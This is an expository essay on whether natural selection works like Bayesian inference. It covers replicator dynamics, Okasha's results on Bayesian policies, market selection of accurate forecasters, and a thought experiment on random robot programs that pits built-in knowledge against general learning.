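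Ruiz-Serra and his colleagues also examined a different payoff rule, based on logarithms, that can be interpreted as Bayesian updating in every game. But under this rule, a strategy that is strictly better than all the others dies out, so players end up cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and defecting in games where cooperation is the better choice for everyone. They therefore warn against treating the Bayesian version as superior.

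A contest that rewards accurate forecasts may still reward them in the wrong proportion. If resources grew with the square of the probability a program gave to the outcome, B would overtake A at the second 1, because the population would in effect count every observation twice. Beygelzimer and colleagues found a different distortion when they simulated bettors who staked only a fifth of what the Kelly rule recommends. The money stayed more evenly spread, and the market price gave recent outcomes more weight than old ones, as if each outcome lost about 4% of its weight every round.

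Fitness can also depend on who else is in the population. A program that steals from slow robots does well only while there are slow robots to steal from. In Bayesian updating, by contrast, the probability a hypothesis gives to the evidence doesn't depend on how many people believe the hypothesis. Harper therefore treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the replicator equation. He also showed that a population close to an evolutionarily stable mix, one that resists small intrusions by other mixes, moves steadily closer to it, as measured by a standard quantity from information theory. But that mix is a balance among the competitors, and a population can reach it without learning anything about the world outside.

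Since Dai left the rules of his contest open, his robots' growth rates might reflect more than the quality of their forecasts.

### Mutation and extinction

The replicator equation has no mutation, so every copy is exact. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) shows that when some copies turn into other types, the population behaves like a Bayesian who thinks the truth may change between rounds. Mutation corresponds to the prediction step of a hidden Markov model, which describes a state that changes at random from one round to the next and is not directly observed.

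Suppose A and B see a hundred 1s, and then the environment switches permanently to 0s. Without mutation, B is ahead by about 8 × 10^24 to one at the switch, and A needs 36 zeros to catch up. If mutation turns 1% of each program's resources into the other program every round, B's lead levels off at about 44 to one before the switch, and A overtakes B at the third zero.

The mutating population recovers faster, but it does worse if the environment never changes. In an endless run of 1s, it loses about 0.014 bits more than B in every round, so there is no longer a fixed limit on how much worse the population can do than its best member. Akyıldız compares evolution with an algorithm for tracking a moving target, and doubts that evolution learns from its whole past. He notes that the influence of old observations fades exponentially fast in many models of this kind.

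Iacovacci argues that mutation makes the Bayesian description of evolution inadequate and proposes causal inference instead. He treats each mutation as a natural experiment, with the parent as the control and the mutant offspring as the treated case, in which selection retains mutations that do no harm. For asexual organisms in a constant environment, he divides the change in mean fitness between generations into two parts. Selection contributes the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness, and mutation contributes its average effect on fitness, weighted by the parents' fitness. For example, if mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 0.1, selection adds 0.05. If mutation also lowers the expected fitness of every type's offspring by 0.02, mean fitness rises by 0.03.

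This is compatible with the Bayesian reading of selection, since Iacovacci treats the selection step as an update by Bayes' rule. His formula also describes where new variants come from and how they affect fitness, which a theory about a fixed list of hypotheses leaves out. Dai's robots do not mutate, so the objection does not apply to them, but it does affect his comparison with real evolution. If evolution is more efficient because it varies partial successes, then the variation that makes it more efficient also makes its updating differ from Bayes' rule for a fixed truth.

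Population size matters even without mutation. In an unlimited population every program keeps some share, however small, but in a finite one the number of robots running a given program can be zero. A population of a million robots has about a one in a thousand chance of containing a particular 30-bit program. If the program is missing, the population can't learn that hypothesis, just as Carla couldn't learn that the coin had two heads.

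A program can also disappear after a promising start. In the example with a hundred 1s, A's share falls to roughly one part in 10^25. A population of any realistic size would have no copies of A left by then, so the switch to 0s would come too late to help it. A rare program may even die out by bad luck while its forecasts are good. Biologists call these chance changes in frequency genetic drift, and Iacovacci's formula also omits them. A finite population therefore resembles a Bayesian who sometimes rounds a small probability down to zero and can never restore it.

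### Inference or relabelling

Biologists disagree about whether any of this makes natural selection a form of inference. Frank wrote in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) that the Bayesian analogy then offered "little more than a match of labels". In his view, calling the old population a prior and the new one a posterior had taught nobody anything significant about selection, though he left open whether someone might yet develop the analogy usefully. He preferred information theory, and showed that the rise in average log fitness due to selection equals a standard measure of the difference between the old and new populations.

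Campbell replied that information theory already depends on Bayesian ideas, because it measures the information in an event by how improbable the event was under a model. In Campbell's view, Frank had built the framework that Frank said was missing. Campbell calls the replicator equation "clearly an instance of Bayes' theorem" and counts any process that involves a Bayesian update as Bayesian inference.

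This definition is too generous if the right algebraic form is enough to satisfy it, because the two savings accounts would then be making inferences. But the analogy has already been more useful than Frank allowed. Shalizi reports that he first found his theorems about Bayesian learning by treating hypotheses as competing replicators, so an idea from evolution led to new results in statistics. The labels are also meaningful in a contest with proportional growth, because fitness there is a probability that a program gave to an event. The limit on the population's losses follows from that. To apply the same limit to beetles, a biologist would first have to show that their growth rates are probabilities of something.

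## Whether individual survivors would reason as Bayesians

Dai claims that each surviving robot would itself approximate a Bayesian reasoner. Defending this claim requires showing that the most successful behaviour in a contest is that of a Bayesian reasoner, and that only a robot that reasons that way would produce it. The first part has a short proof, but the second is false. The weaker conclusion is that the survivors would be as-if Bayesians, meaning agents whose behaviour matches that of a Bayesian reasoner, whatever goes on inside them.

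### The best response to a rustle

Suppose a predator is near a foraging animal one time in ten. If a predator is near, the animal hears a rustle with probability 0.8. If no predator is near, the wind makes a rustle with probability 0.2. An animal that flees loses feeding time and has 8 offspring. One that stays has 10 if there is no predator and none if there is.

A policy assigns an act to every signal. With two signals and two acts, the animal could have any of four policies.

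| Policy | Expected offspring |
|---|---|
| Always stay | 9.00 |
| Always flee | 8.00 |
| Flee only after a rustle | 9.28 |
| Flee only after silence | 7.72 |

The animal that flees only after a rustle hears one 26% of the time and then has 8 offspring, which adds 2.08 to its average. In 72% of cases there is no rustle and no predator, and it has 10 offspring, which adds 7.2. In the remaining 2%, a predator is present but makes no sound, and the animal has no offspring.

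A Bayesian reasoner would reach the same policy by updating its probability that a predator is present. After a rustle, that probability rises from 10% to about 31%. Staying would then yield 6.9 offspring on average, fewer than fleeing, so the reasoner flees. After silence, the probability falls to about 2.7%, and staying would yield 9.7, so it stays.

Okasha (2012), in *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, proved that the two routes always lead to the same place. The expected offspring of a policy are

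the sum over all signals E of P(E) × (expected offspring of the chosen act, given E).

Each signal contributes one term to the sum, and a policy can choose the act for one signal without affecting its choice for any other. The sum is therefore largest when every term is as large as possible, which happens when the policy chooses, after each signal, the act that a Bayesian who knew the true frequencies would choose. Any policy that chooses a worse act after even one signal yields fewer offspring on average. The proof covers any finite number of signals, acts and states of the world.

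An older theorem, due to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, shows that free information never lowers the expected payoff of an agent who updates by Bayes' rule. Ignoring the information is therefore no better than updating on it, but the theorem leaves open whether another way of using it would be better still. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating* gives the example of an animal that learns a predator is near but can't tell whether it is a snake or a leopard. Snakes are twice as common as leopards. Climbing a tree yields 4 offspring if the predator is a snake and none if it is a leopard, while running yields 1 and 2. A very cautious animal runs, because that guarantees at least one offspring, while a Bayesian climbs. Including the half of the time when there is no predator, the cautious animal averages 5.67 offspring, the Bayesian 6.33, and an animal that ignores warnings 5.

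The policy is best only for the frequencies in the animal's own surroundings. To get from good behaviour to a reasoner with beliefs, Okasha supposes that past selection has made the animal's starting probabilities match those frequencies. Its prior probability of meeting a predator is therefore one in ten, because that is how often predators come, and it would be different where they were more or less common. The argument supports Dai on Bayesian behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect the universal distribution.

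### Reading probabilities off behaviour

Observers may also learn little about an agent's prior from its behaviour. In the rustle example, the animal should flee whenever the probability of a predator exceeds 20%. If it knows how reliable rustles are, any prior between about 6% and 50% leads it to flee after a rustle and stay after silence. Even years of observation would not narrow that range if the payoffs stayed the same.

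The animal's choices would put closer limits on its probabilities if they were more varied, for example if it lost more by fleeing on some days than on others. The statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a theorem. If an agent's preferences among a rich enough set of acts follow certain consistency rules, there is exactly one way to assign probabilities so that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

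William Cooper connects Savage's theorem to biology in *The Evolution of Reason*, a book Meeker had recommended to the Everything List. In the chapter *The Evolutionary Derivation of Decision Logic*, Cooper (2001) starts with the strategies by which organisms live and reproduce, and argues that they lead to the standard theory of decision under uncertainty. The next chapter, *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, contains a theorem that organisms obey Savage's postulates if their ways of choosing are evolutionarily stable, meaning that rare variants can't displace them. Subjective probabilities then follow from Savage's theorem. Okasha considers one decision problem with known frequencies, whereas Cooper tries to derive consistency across all of an organism's choices, then extends his argument to deductive logic and mathematics.

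Miller (2009), in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, explains the first step with two stories. In the first, some animals have shells and others do not, and when predators find them, some dig and others run. After many generations under the same conditions, the combination that grows fastest takes over. In the second, a smuggler must choose between a speedboat and a fishing dinghy, and then between bluffing and running if the coastguard stops him. He could draw the same diagram and do the same calculation, with utility in place of offspring.

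Miller doubts that the parallel extends to real environments, because the possible situations are so many, and change so often, that selection could never remove bad responses one at a time. According to Miller, Cooper answers that selection would come to favour individuals who can work out the probabilities and payoffs for whatever situation they are in. Cooper admits that this would hardly seem a serious possibility if it had not already happened in human beings. Miller replies that it hasn't happened. In his view, people guess at the best course of action and correct their mistakes as they discover them, so there are no subjective probabilities for evolution to explain.

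Dai can avoid part of this dispute because, with enough random programs, some robot has a complete Bayesian program at the start. He doesn't need to explain how such a program could develop by stages. But Miller also argues that an agent's choices may fit Savage's description perfectly while the agent follows a quite different procedure, and this does apply to the robots.

The simplest such procedure is a lookup table, which lists every possible sequence of signals with an act beside each. It contains no probabilities, yet it passes every test that a Bayesian passes. But a table for twenty signals, each a rustle or a silence, needs about a million rows, and one for 300 signals needs more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. If programs are generated by coin flips, large tables will be far rarer than short programs that calculate a response.

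Yet a short program need not calculate probabilities either. Suppose a predator is either close by or absent for a whole hour, and each minute independently brings a rustle or a silence with the same chances as before. Each rustle multiplies the odds of a predator by four, and each silence divides them by four. The odds start at 1 to 9, and the animal should flee if they exceed 1 to 4 at the end of the hour, which happens exactly when rustles outnumber silences. A robot that adds one for each rustle, subtracts one for each silence and flees on a positive total therefore always makes the best possible choice. Okasha cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's work on rules of thumb like this, and warns against confusing animals that use them with animals that have something like beliefs.

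The running total is arguably a kind of belief, since it rises and falls in step with the logarithm of the odds. But a robot that flees on any positive total will run too soon if the payoff for fleeing drops to 5 offspring. The animal should then flee only when a predator is more likely than not, which requires at least two more rustles than silences. A robot that stores the odds separately from the payoffs can adjust at once. Inner probabilities can therefore be an advantage in a contest where payoffs vary, but not in one where they are fixed.

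### Risks that a whole lineage shares

The proof about policies assumes that the policy with the highest expected number of offspring takes over. This is reasonable in a large population if each animal encounters predators independently, because good and bad luck average out, but it can fail when many animals share the same luck.

In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, Okasha (2011) compares two types of animal. Type A always leaves 5 offspring, while Type B leaves 9 or 1 with equal probability. If each B's number is independent of the others', a large group of Bs averages about 5 each, and neither type gains on the other. But suppose the number depends on the weather, so that every B leaves 9 in a mild year and 1 in a harsh one. After five mild years and five harsh ones, a single B has 9^5 descendants, or about 59,000, while a single A has 5^10, or nearly 9.8 million.

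In the second case, long-run growth depends on the geometric mean, the steady yearly rate that would produce the same total growth. It is 5 for type A and only 3 for type B, so the As take over in almost every long history. Both types still have the same expected number of descendants, but only because a few extraordinarily lucky histories raise the average for the Bs.

Shared risk also changes which policy is best. Suppose the same predator threatens a whole lineage at once, and all its members hear the same sounds. Fleeing only after a rustle still gives the highest expected number of offspring, but a lineage that does this dies out the first time a predator arrives silently, which has a 2% chance of happening in each generation and about an 87% chance within a hundred generations. Always fleeing is safe and multiplies the lineage by 8 per generation. The lineage does better still with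 what biologists call bet-hedging, where all its members flee after a rustle and about 14% of them also flee after silence. It then multiplies by about 8.85 per generation over the long run.

An animal that flees from silence gives up 1.7 expected offspring. Judging by its behaviour, we would conclude that it thought a predator 20% likely, the level at which fleeing and staying are equally good. The true probability is 2.7%. Okasha describes a general formula for this distortion, which the biologist John McNamara published in 1995. Selection acts as if the true probability of each state were divided by the population's average success in that state. After silence, the bet-hedging lineage averages 9.7 offspring per member if there is no predator and 1.1 if there is one. Silence occurs without a predator with probability 0.72 and with one with probability 0.02. Dividing 0.72 by 9.7 and 0.02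 by 1.1 gives odds of four to one against a predator, or a probability of 20%.

The animals therefore look like Bayesians with false beliefs. One can recover the true probabilities by measuring an act's payoff as a share of the next generation instead of a number of offspring, but Okasha doubts that an organism could know how the rest of its population will do. His doubt applies to an animal that works out each choice, but not to one that inherits a tendency to flee from one silence in seven, since it doesn't need that knowledge.

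Cooper (2001) meets a similar complication in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Nonclassical Logics*. His derivation of Savage's postulates assumes a constant growth rate. When he lets the rate vary at random from season to season, the stable strategies follow a nonclassical logic. In *Broadening the Evolutionary Foundation of Classical Logic*, he calls the original model "alarmingly simplistic" but shows that it can at least accommodate sexual reproduction and limits on population size.

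There is some evidence that real animals depart from the standard theory. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers one option to another should also prefer a lottery ticket for the first to an otherwise identical ticket for the second. Okasha reports experiments in which rats broke this rule in much the same way as people do. People are also known to be bad at working out conditional probabilities. Okasha suggests, as a possibility to explore, that shared risk is part of the explanation. The experiments show that evolution can produce successful animals that are poor Bayesians, even by the as-if standard.

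Dai's robots do not reproduce, so each one has to survive every round itself, with no relatives whose luck could offset its own. Suppose a robot can bet its resources on the next symbol at even odds, and the symbol is a 1 nine times out of ten. If it stakes everything on 1, its expected return is 1.8 times its stake, but the first 0 ruins it. If it puts 90% on 1 and 10% on 0, its resources grow by about 44% a round in the long run, and no other division makes them grow faster. A robot in this kind of contest therefore gains from knowing that the probability is 90% rather than 80%, which would not help it if it only had to name the more likely symbol.

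### Whether accurate forecasters take the wealth

Economists have studied the same question in markets. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, trace it to a 1950s debate about whether firms maximise profits. Critics pointed out that managers lack the information to do the calculations. Milton Friedman and others answered that firms which happened to act like profit maximisers would prosper and the rest would lose their resources, so economists could assume maximisation without supposing that anyone calculated. Others later argued in the same way that traders who predict better than average should accumulate wealth, and that prices should come to reflect their opinions.

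Nobody tested this reasoning formally for decades, and the first results were mixed. According to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their next outcome (the Kelly rule) end up with all the wealth. But if nobody follows that rule, the richest traders need not be the best forecasters.

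For example, suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and anyone can bet on it at even odds. One robot knows the true probability but stakes half its resources on heads in every round. Another wrongly believes the probability is 55% and follows the Kelly rule, so it stakes a tenth. In the long run, the second robot's resources grow by 1.5% a round. The first robot's shrink by about 3% a round, despite its better forecast, because it bets too much.

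Sandroni found that traders with accurate beliefs do win out when everyone chooses how much to save and is equally patient. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, the weight a person gives next year's consumption relative to this year's. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, then showed that in a complete market, beliefs and discount factors alone determine who survives. A market is complete if, for every possible future, people can buy a claim to goods delivered only in that future, such as a sack of grain delivered only if it rains on Tuesday.

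The reason is that traders in a complete market keep exchanging claims until no further exchange would benefit both sides. At that point, for any two traders A and B and any history x of t rounds,

(A's marginal utility) / (B's marginal utility) = constant × (d_B / d_A)^t × P_B(x) / P_A(x).

Marginal utility is the value of a little more consumption, and it rises without limit as consumption falls towards zero. The discount factors are d_A and d_B, and P_A(x) and P_B(x) are the probabilities that the traders initially gave to x. If B forecasts better than A and they are equally patient, the right-hand side grows without limit. B's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because the total supply of goods is limited. A's marginal utility must therefore grow without limit, so A's consumption falls towards zero. Attitudes to risk affect how quickly this happens, but not who survives.

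Under the formula, patience can also compensate for error. Suppose the coin is fair. A knows this and has a discount factor of 0.95, while B thinks heads has a probability of 60% and has a discount factor of 0.98. B's log loss is about 0.029 bits per round higher than A's, but its greater patience gives it an advantage of about 0.045 bits per round, so B eventually drives A out. A less accurate robot could likewise drive out a more accurate one if it consumed less and saved more.

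Blume and Easley also found that, among traders who learn, the market selects for Bayesians whose priors include the truth, all else equal, and among these it favours the ones with fewer parameters to estimate. Suppose Anna and Ben both watch a fair coin. Anna assumes that it has a fixed probability of heads and tries to learn it. Ben allows a different probability after each possible pair of preceding tosses, so he has four numbers to learn. Both will converge on 50%, but a Bayesian who starts with a smooth prior over k numbers loses about (k/2) × log2(n) bits over n tosses, relative to someone who knew the truth from the start. After a thousand tosses, Anna has lost about 5 bits and Ben about 20. Under proportional growth, Anna is then roughly 30,000 times richer than Ben, leaving aside a constant factor, and her lead keeps growing.

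The universal distribution does well by this standard, because its loss relative to the truth never exceeds a fixed number of bits, while Anna's grows without limit. So a robot that could reason with it would also eventually overtake Anna in any environment with a short description.

When traders learn and differ in patience, the market results are less settled than the 2006 paper suggested. One of its theorems stated a sufficient condition for a trader's share of the wealth to vanish in those cases, but Massari (2013) gave a counterexample in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*.

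More seriously, the conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete. Suppose robots can store surplus food but can't trade claims on future harvests. A robot that exaggerates the danger of famine may build a larger reserve than one that judges it correctly. Blume and Easley show that in such markets the traders' tastes can affect their survival and accurate beliefs may not prevail. Dai does not mention trade, and his robots probably could not insure one another against every possible event.

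Survival can also conflict with maximising expected gain. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximise the expected value of their future dividends almost surely fail eventually. Firms that pay out less have a chance of lasting forever. After enough time, nearly all the surviving firms are ones that did not maximise expected dividends.

Finally, nearly all the traders in these models are Bayesians from the start. This assumption is weaker than it seems, because any robot that announces a probability for each next symbol is an as-if Bayesian. Multiplying its announced probabilities along a sequence gives a probability for that sequence, and applying Bayes' rule to these sequence probabilities gives back the robot's forecasts. For example, a robot that always announces 50%, whatever it sees, forecasts like a Bayesian who was certain from the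 start that the coin was fair. For pure forecasters, the claim that survivors are as-if Bayesians therefore rules out almost nothing, and what matters is which prior they have.

### Rivals to Bayes' rule and to accurate perception

The claim is more substantive for agents that hold explicit probabilities for a list of hypotheses, because these agents can break Bayes' rule when they update. The philosopher Igor Douven has run simulations in which agents who use Bayes' rule compete with agents who also give a bonus to the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. The bonus helps in some settings, partly because it can make agents confident of the truth sooner.

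The rustle example shows how this can be consistent with the proof that no policy does better than the Bayesian one. Suppose two animals initially assign a 5% probability to a predator being present, when the true frequency is 10%. The first uses Bayes' rule. A rustle raises its probability to 17%, which is below the 20% at which it should flee, so it stays and averages 9 offspring. The second makes the same update, then adds 0.1 to the probability of the hypothesis that best explains the sound and rescales. This brings its probability of a predator to 25%, so it flees and averages 9.28 offspring.

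The bonus helped because it corrected a prior that was too low. If predators really came only 5% of the time, the Bayesian would average 9.5 offspring and the other animal 9.44. The bonus can also make up for a bad rule of choice. If an animal has the correct prior but won't flee until it is 35% sure, updating by Bayes' rule after a rustle would bring it only to 31%, and it would stay. The bonus raises that to 37%, so it runs. Okasha states that his result singles out Bayes' rule only for animals that start with the right probabilities and then choose the act with the highest expected payoff.

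A random program may not have a sound prior or update it in a Bayesian way. A contest selects whole robots, so a robot with two errors that cancel does as well as a robot with none. Some survivors of a short contest in a stable environment could therefore have a poor prior and update it in a non-Bayesian way. They would be vulnerable as soon as the frequency of predators changed, or how much a robot loses by fleeing.

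Donald Hoffman, Chetan Prakash and colleagues drew a more radical conclusion, that natural selection generally does not favour accurate perception. Their "fitness beats truth" theorem compares two strategies. An animal using the truth strategy works out the most probable state of the world and acts as if that state were actual. One using the fitness strategy acts only on expected payoff, without estimating the state of the world. They proved that the fitness strategy's advantage holds more generally as the number of possible perceptions grows.

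Even after a rustle, the chance that there is no predator is 69%. An animal using the truth strategy acts on this most probable state, so it stays and averages 9 offspring, while one using the fitness strategy flees and averages 9.28. But a Bayesian who considers both probabilities also flees, which is the policy that Okasha's proof supports. The truth strategy loses because it treats 69% as certainty. The theorem is therefore evidence against reasoners who keep only their best guess, but not against Bayesian reasoners.

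The fitness strategy does strengthen the doubt about inner probabilities, since an animal using it needs only a number for how good each act is after each signal. Published replies to Hoffman and his colleagues have concentrated on this point. The philosopher Manolo Martínez argued that their reasoning works only for animals that respond to simple cues, and that an animal that has to combine several pieces of information to find out what is useful does best to work out first how things are. Marlene Berke and colleagues found that accurate perception evolved in simulations where an animal's goals changed while its perceptual system stayed fixed.

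Changing goals would have this effect because an animal can need far less memory if it stores probabilities separately from goals. Suppose it can distinguish 1,000 scenes and has 50 goals, and fleeing sets back each goal by a different amount. It needs 50,000 entries to store the right response to every combination of scene and goal, but only 1,050 to store the probability of a predator in each scene and the probability at which it should flee under each goal. Among programs written by coin flips, the shorter design will be far more common, so Dai's robots are more likely to have something like beliefs if the contest makes them use the same information for many purposes.

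## Built-in knowledge against general learning

Dai's robots compete in one particular environment. A robot whose program already contained a description of that environment would have nothing to learn, so it is not obvious why the survivors should have a prior broad enough for environments they will never meet. Dai's explanation relies on the simplicity of the universal distribution. Whether robots with this simple prior outcompete robots with built-in knowledge depends largely on how many robots there are.

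### How many robots are too many

A specialist is a robot whose program contains a description of its actual environment, while a general learner must infer that description from observations. Dai did not calculate which would win, but a rough calculation is possible with a few assumptions. Coin flips generate N programs, and all the robots start with equal resources. Each robot's resources then grow in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. The environment is deterministic, and its shortest description is K bits long. Thinking uses no resources, and a general learner can predict with the universal distribution, which real programs can only approximate.

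A specialist's program takes K bits for the description plus s bits for the instructions that run it and turn its output into forecasts. A general learner's program takes g bits. It also has to run descriptions and weigh many of them against each other, so g should be larger than s unless the programming language makes learning unusually easy to express.

Among N random programs, we should expect about N × 2^-g general learners and N × 2^-(s+K) specialists. The specialists lose nothing, while each general learner loses about K bits before it has identified the environment. It then has only 2^-K times the resources of a specialist. Measured in units of one specialist's resources, the two groups hold

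general learners: N × 2^-g × 2^-K

specialists: N × 2^-(s+K).

The specialists are ahead by a factor of 2^(g-s). This factor does not depend on K, because a more complicated environment makes specialists rarer and increases the losses from learning by the same factor.

However, the rarity of specialists and the disadvantage of learning cancel only if there are enough robots for specialists to appear. Suppose g is 50, s is 10 and K is 200.

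| Robots | Expected general learners | Expected specialists | Who ends up with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^40 (about 10^12) | 0.001 | almost 0 | usually neither is present |
| 2^100 (about 10^30) | 2^50 | 2^-110 | general learners |
| 2^220 (about 10^66) | 2^170 | 1,024 | specialists, by 2^40 to one |

With 2^210 robots, the expected number of specialists is one, and there is about a 63% chance of at least one. A single specialist ends up with about a trillion times the resources of all the general learners together. Dai asked only that the initial number of robots be "sufficiently large", but on these assumptions it must also not be too large for the general learners to prevail.

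The range between the two limits is very large in this example, but it shrinks as the environment gets simpler. If K were 40, specialists would be as common as general learners. If K were 20, specialists would be a million times as common, and most crowds that contained any specialists would contain no general learners. Dai's conclusion therefore holds only if the environment's complexity is well above g - s.

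The example also casts doubt on Dai's phrase "significant probability". The universal distribution assigns this environment a probability of about 2^-200, or one in 10^60, while the specialist assigns it a probability of 1. A general learner can compete from such a low starting probability only if its rivals start no better.

### Robots that know part of the answer

A robot may also have part of the environment's program built in. The universal distribution treats every bit of that program as an unknown coin flip. If a robot instead has the first k bits fixed correctly and treats only the rest as unknown, its own program takes about g + k bits, so it is 2^k times as rare as a general learner with nothing built in. But it has only K - k bits left to learn, so it ends up 2^k times as rich. The two factors cancel again, so the robots with k correct bits have the same expected total wealth for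 every k.

With 2^100 robots, about 2^50 are general learners with nothing built in, 2^25 have 25 correct bits built in, and one has 50. There are 51 groups, one for each number of correct bits from 0 to 50, and they hold roughly equal resources, so the robots with nothing built in hold only about a fiftieth of these learners' total. The richest robot knows a quarter of the description from the start. It can still learn any environment whose description begins with the same 50 bits, but it gives every other environment a probability of zero unless it reserves some weight for them. If Dai meant that each survivor's prior would be the universal distribution with some peculiarities mixed in, they would be substantial.

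Other robots may learn with shorter programs and smaller losses because they are less general. Suppose a lamp repeats a cycle of 180 ons and offs in no particular order. Describing this lamp might take 180 bits for the cycle and 20 for the instruction to repeat it, which gives K = 200. A robot could guess at random for the first 180 checks, memorise what it saw and play it back from then on. If this program takes 30 bits, it is 2^20 times as common as a general learner. It also loses 20 bits less while learning, so robots of this kind end up, as a group, 2^40 times as rich as the general learners. About a billion robots would be enough to produce one of this kind. But if the cycle had 181 steps, the robot would go wrong early in the second cycle and never recover.

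In all these cases, the expected total for the robots that run a given program is proportional to 2 to the minus (program length + log loss). The sum in brackets is 250 for the general learner and 210 for both the specialist and the robot that memorises the cycle. Among programs short enough to appear, the one with the smallest sum does best. A general learner's sum is moderate in every environment, but another program will often have a smaller one in the environment where the contest takes place. Similarly, the markets that Blume and Easley studied favoured learners with fewer parameters to estimate. So even within the right range of N, Dai's argument holds only in an environment where every short, narrow learner fails.

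### What it costs to stay able to learn

The analysis so far assumes that computation uses no resources, but a general learner that keeps checking alternatives continues to use them after it has found the right description. If the checking takes 1% of its resources each round, the learner loses about 0.0145 bits a round relative to a robot that doesn't do it. After about 13,800 rounds, these losses add up to more than the 200 bits it lost while learning. Where specialists exist, their lead over the general learner then grows without limit.

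Where no robots have the right knowledge built in, the general learners compete with robots that learn for a while and then stop. If the instructions for stopping add ten bits to the program, these robots start out about a thousand times as rare as the general learners, but they catch up within 700 rounds of stopping. They do well as long as they settled on the right description of the environment and nothing unexpected happens. A lamp that stays on for a million minutes and then begins to flash would ruin a robot that stopped learning after ten thousand minutes. Until something like that happens, the survivors may be robots that started with a broad prior but can no longer use it.

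Learning has disadvantages for animals too. Experiments on fruit flies have linked the formation of long-term memories to shorter lives and fewer offspring, and cabbage white butterflies that learn better have fewer eggs. Many species learn only for part of their lives. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, note that some birds can learn new songs only in their first weeks, while others can learn them all their lives. They add that biologists know much more about how such periods work than about why they exist.

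### When change makes learning worthwhile

Built-in knowledge is less useful in a changing environment, but only some kinds of change favour learning. *On the Evolution of Learning* summarises the biologist David Stephens's argument that evolution favours learning when conditions differ from one generation to the next but stay regular within each lifetime.

For example, suppose an animal lives for ten days and looks for food once a day, on the left or on the right. One type always goes left. Another picks a side at random on the first day, finds out where the food is, and from then on goes to the side where the food last was. Its ability to learn uses up the equivalent of one meal over its life.

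| Where the food is | Always goes left | Learns |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 10 meals | 8.5 meals |
| On one side for each generation, chosen by a coin flip | 5 meals | 8.5 meals |
| On a side chosen by a coin flip every day | 5 meals | 4 meals |

These are averages, and in the second case the animals that always go left actually get either ten meals or none, so the whole lineage starves the first time the food is on the right for a generation. In the third case, where the food was yesterday doesn't help predict where it is today, so the animals get no benefit from what they give up to learn.

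Soapberry bugs fit Stephens's account. Frankenhuis and Walasek describe how storms in Oklahoma kill these insects at random, so the ratio of females to males varies. Males there guard their mates when rivals are common and look for new ones when rivals are few. In Florida, where the weather is milder and the ratio is stable, males guard by the same amount even when researchers vary the ratio in a laboratory.

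Selection can also change what an animal learns easily. *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, by Dunlap and Stephens (2014), reports a test of this on fruit flies. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, they paired a bad taste with either a colour or an odour for dozens of generations and varied how reliable each signal was. Aimee Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news site of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that some populations evolved to learn about odours better than colours and others the reverse, as their model had predicted. Like a robot with some of the bits built in, the flies inherited a tendency to learn from the kind of signal that had been reliable for their ancestors, rather than the knowledge that a particular odour meant a bad taste.

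The length of a life also matters. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between two levers. One always gives a reward of zero. The other has an average reward that is fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, with a mean of -1. The agent can try the uncertain lever for a while, then choose whichever lever seems better for the rest of its life.

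In the easiest version of their problem, a single pull reveals the uncertain lever's payoff exactly. That pull gives up 1 on average. If the lever's payoff is normally distributed between lifetimes with a standard deviation of 1, the lever is worth pulling about 16% of the time. Knowing the payoff is worth about 0.083 per remaining pull, so trying the lever is worthwhile only if the agent lives for at least 14 pulls. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the lever is worth pulling only about 2% of the time, and the agent has to live for at least 237 pulls.

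Noise makes learning slower, and Lange and Sprekeler found a sharp boundary between conditions where the best agent explores and conditions where it never does. They also trained neural networks across a range of conditions and found much the same boundary. Near it, some of 1,000 networks that started from different random settings explored and learned, while the rest always chose the safe lever. Some of the networks that never explored would have gained a great deal from adapting if they had lived long enough. Hard-wired behaviour can therefore be best for things that are too complicated to learn in a lifetime, as well as for things that never change.

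A short contest would also disadvantage Dai's general learners. A robot that needs to lose 200 bits before it knows its environment gains little from a contest that ends after 50. But training shaped the networks' fixed behaviour over very many lifetimes, whereas Dai's robots can have useful built-in knowledge only by luck.

### From learned to inborn

Living things can acquire built-in knowledge gradually, and learning may help them do it. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this idea, now called the Baldwin effect, in 1896. At first, each generation has to learn a useful behaviour anew, because offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. Individuals who need to learn less of it have an advantage, so genes that supply parts of it spread until the behaviour is inborn.

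In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated an extreme case in which each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the roughly one million ways to set them is useful. Each connection has a gene that sets it correctly, sets it wrongly or leaves it open to learning. An organism learns by trying random settings for its open connections, and it keeps the right combination if it finds it. An almost correct network is no more useful than a completely wrong one, so without learning, selection can't favor networks that are closer to correct.

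*The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks* (Harvey, 1993) gives the population as 1,000 organisms. Each gene starts out correct with probability 0.25, wrong with probability 0.25 and open with probability 0.5. Each organism gets up to 1,000 tries to find the right network. Its fitness is 20 if it is born with that network and 1 if it never finds it. Between those extremes, fitness falls steadily with the number of tries needed.

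At the start, only about three organisms in a thousand have no wrong genes. These typically have about 13 open connections, which gives each roughly a one in nine chance of finding the right settings in 1,000 tries. Their expected fitness is 2.1 with 13 open connections, 7.9 with ten and 19.4 with five. Learning thus lets selection favor each additional correct gene in these organisms, whereas without learning only a complete set would raise fitness.

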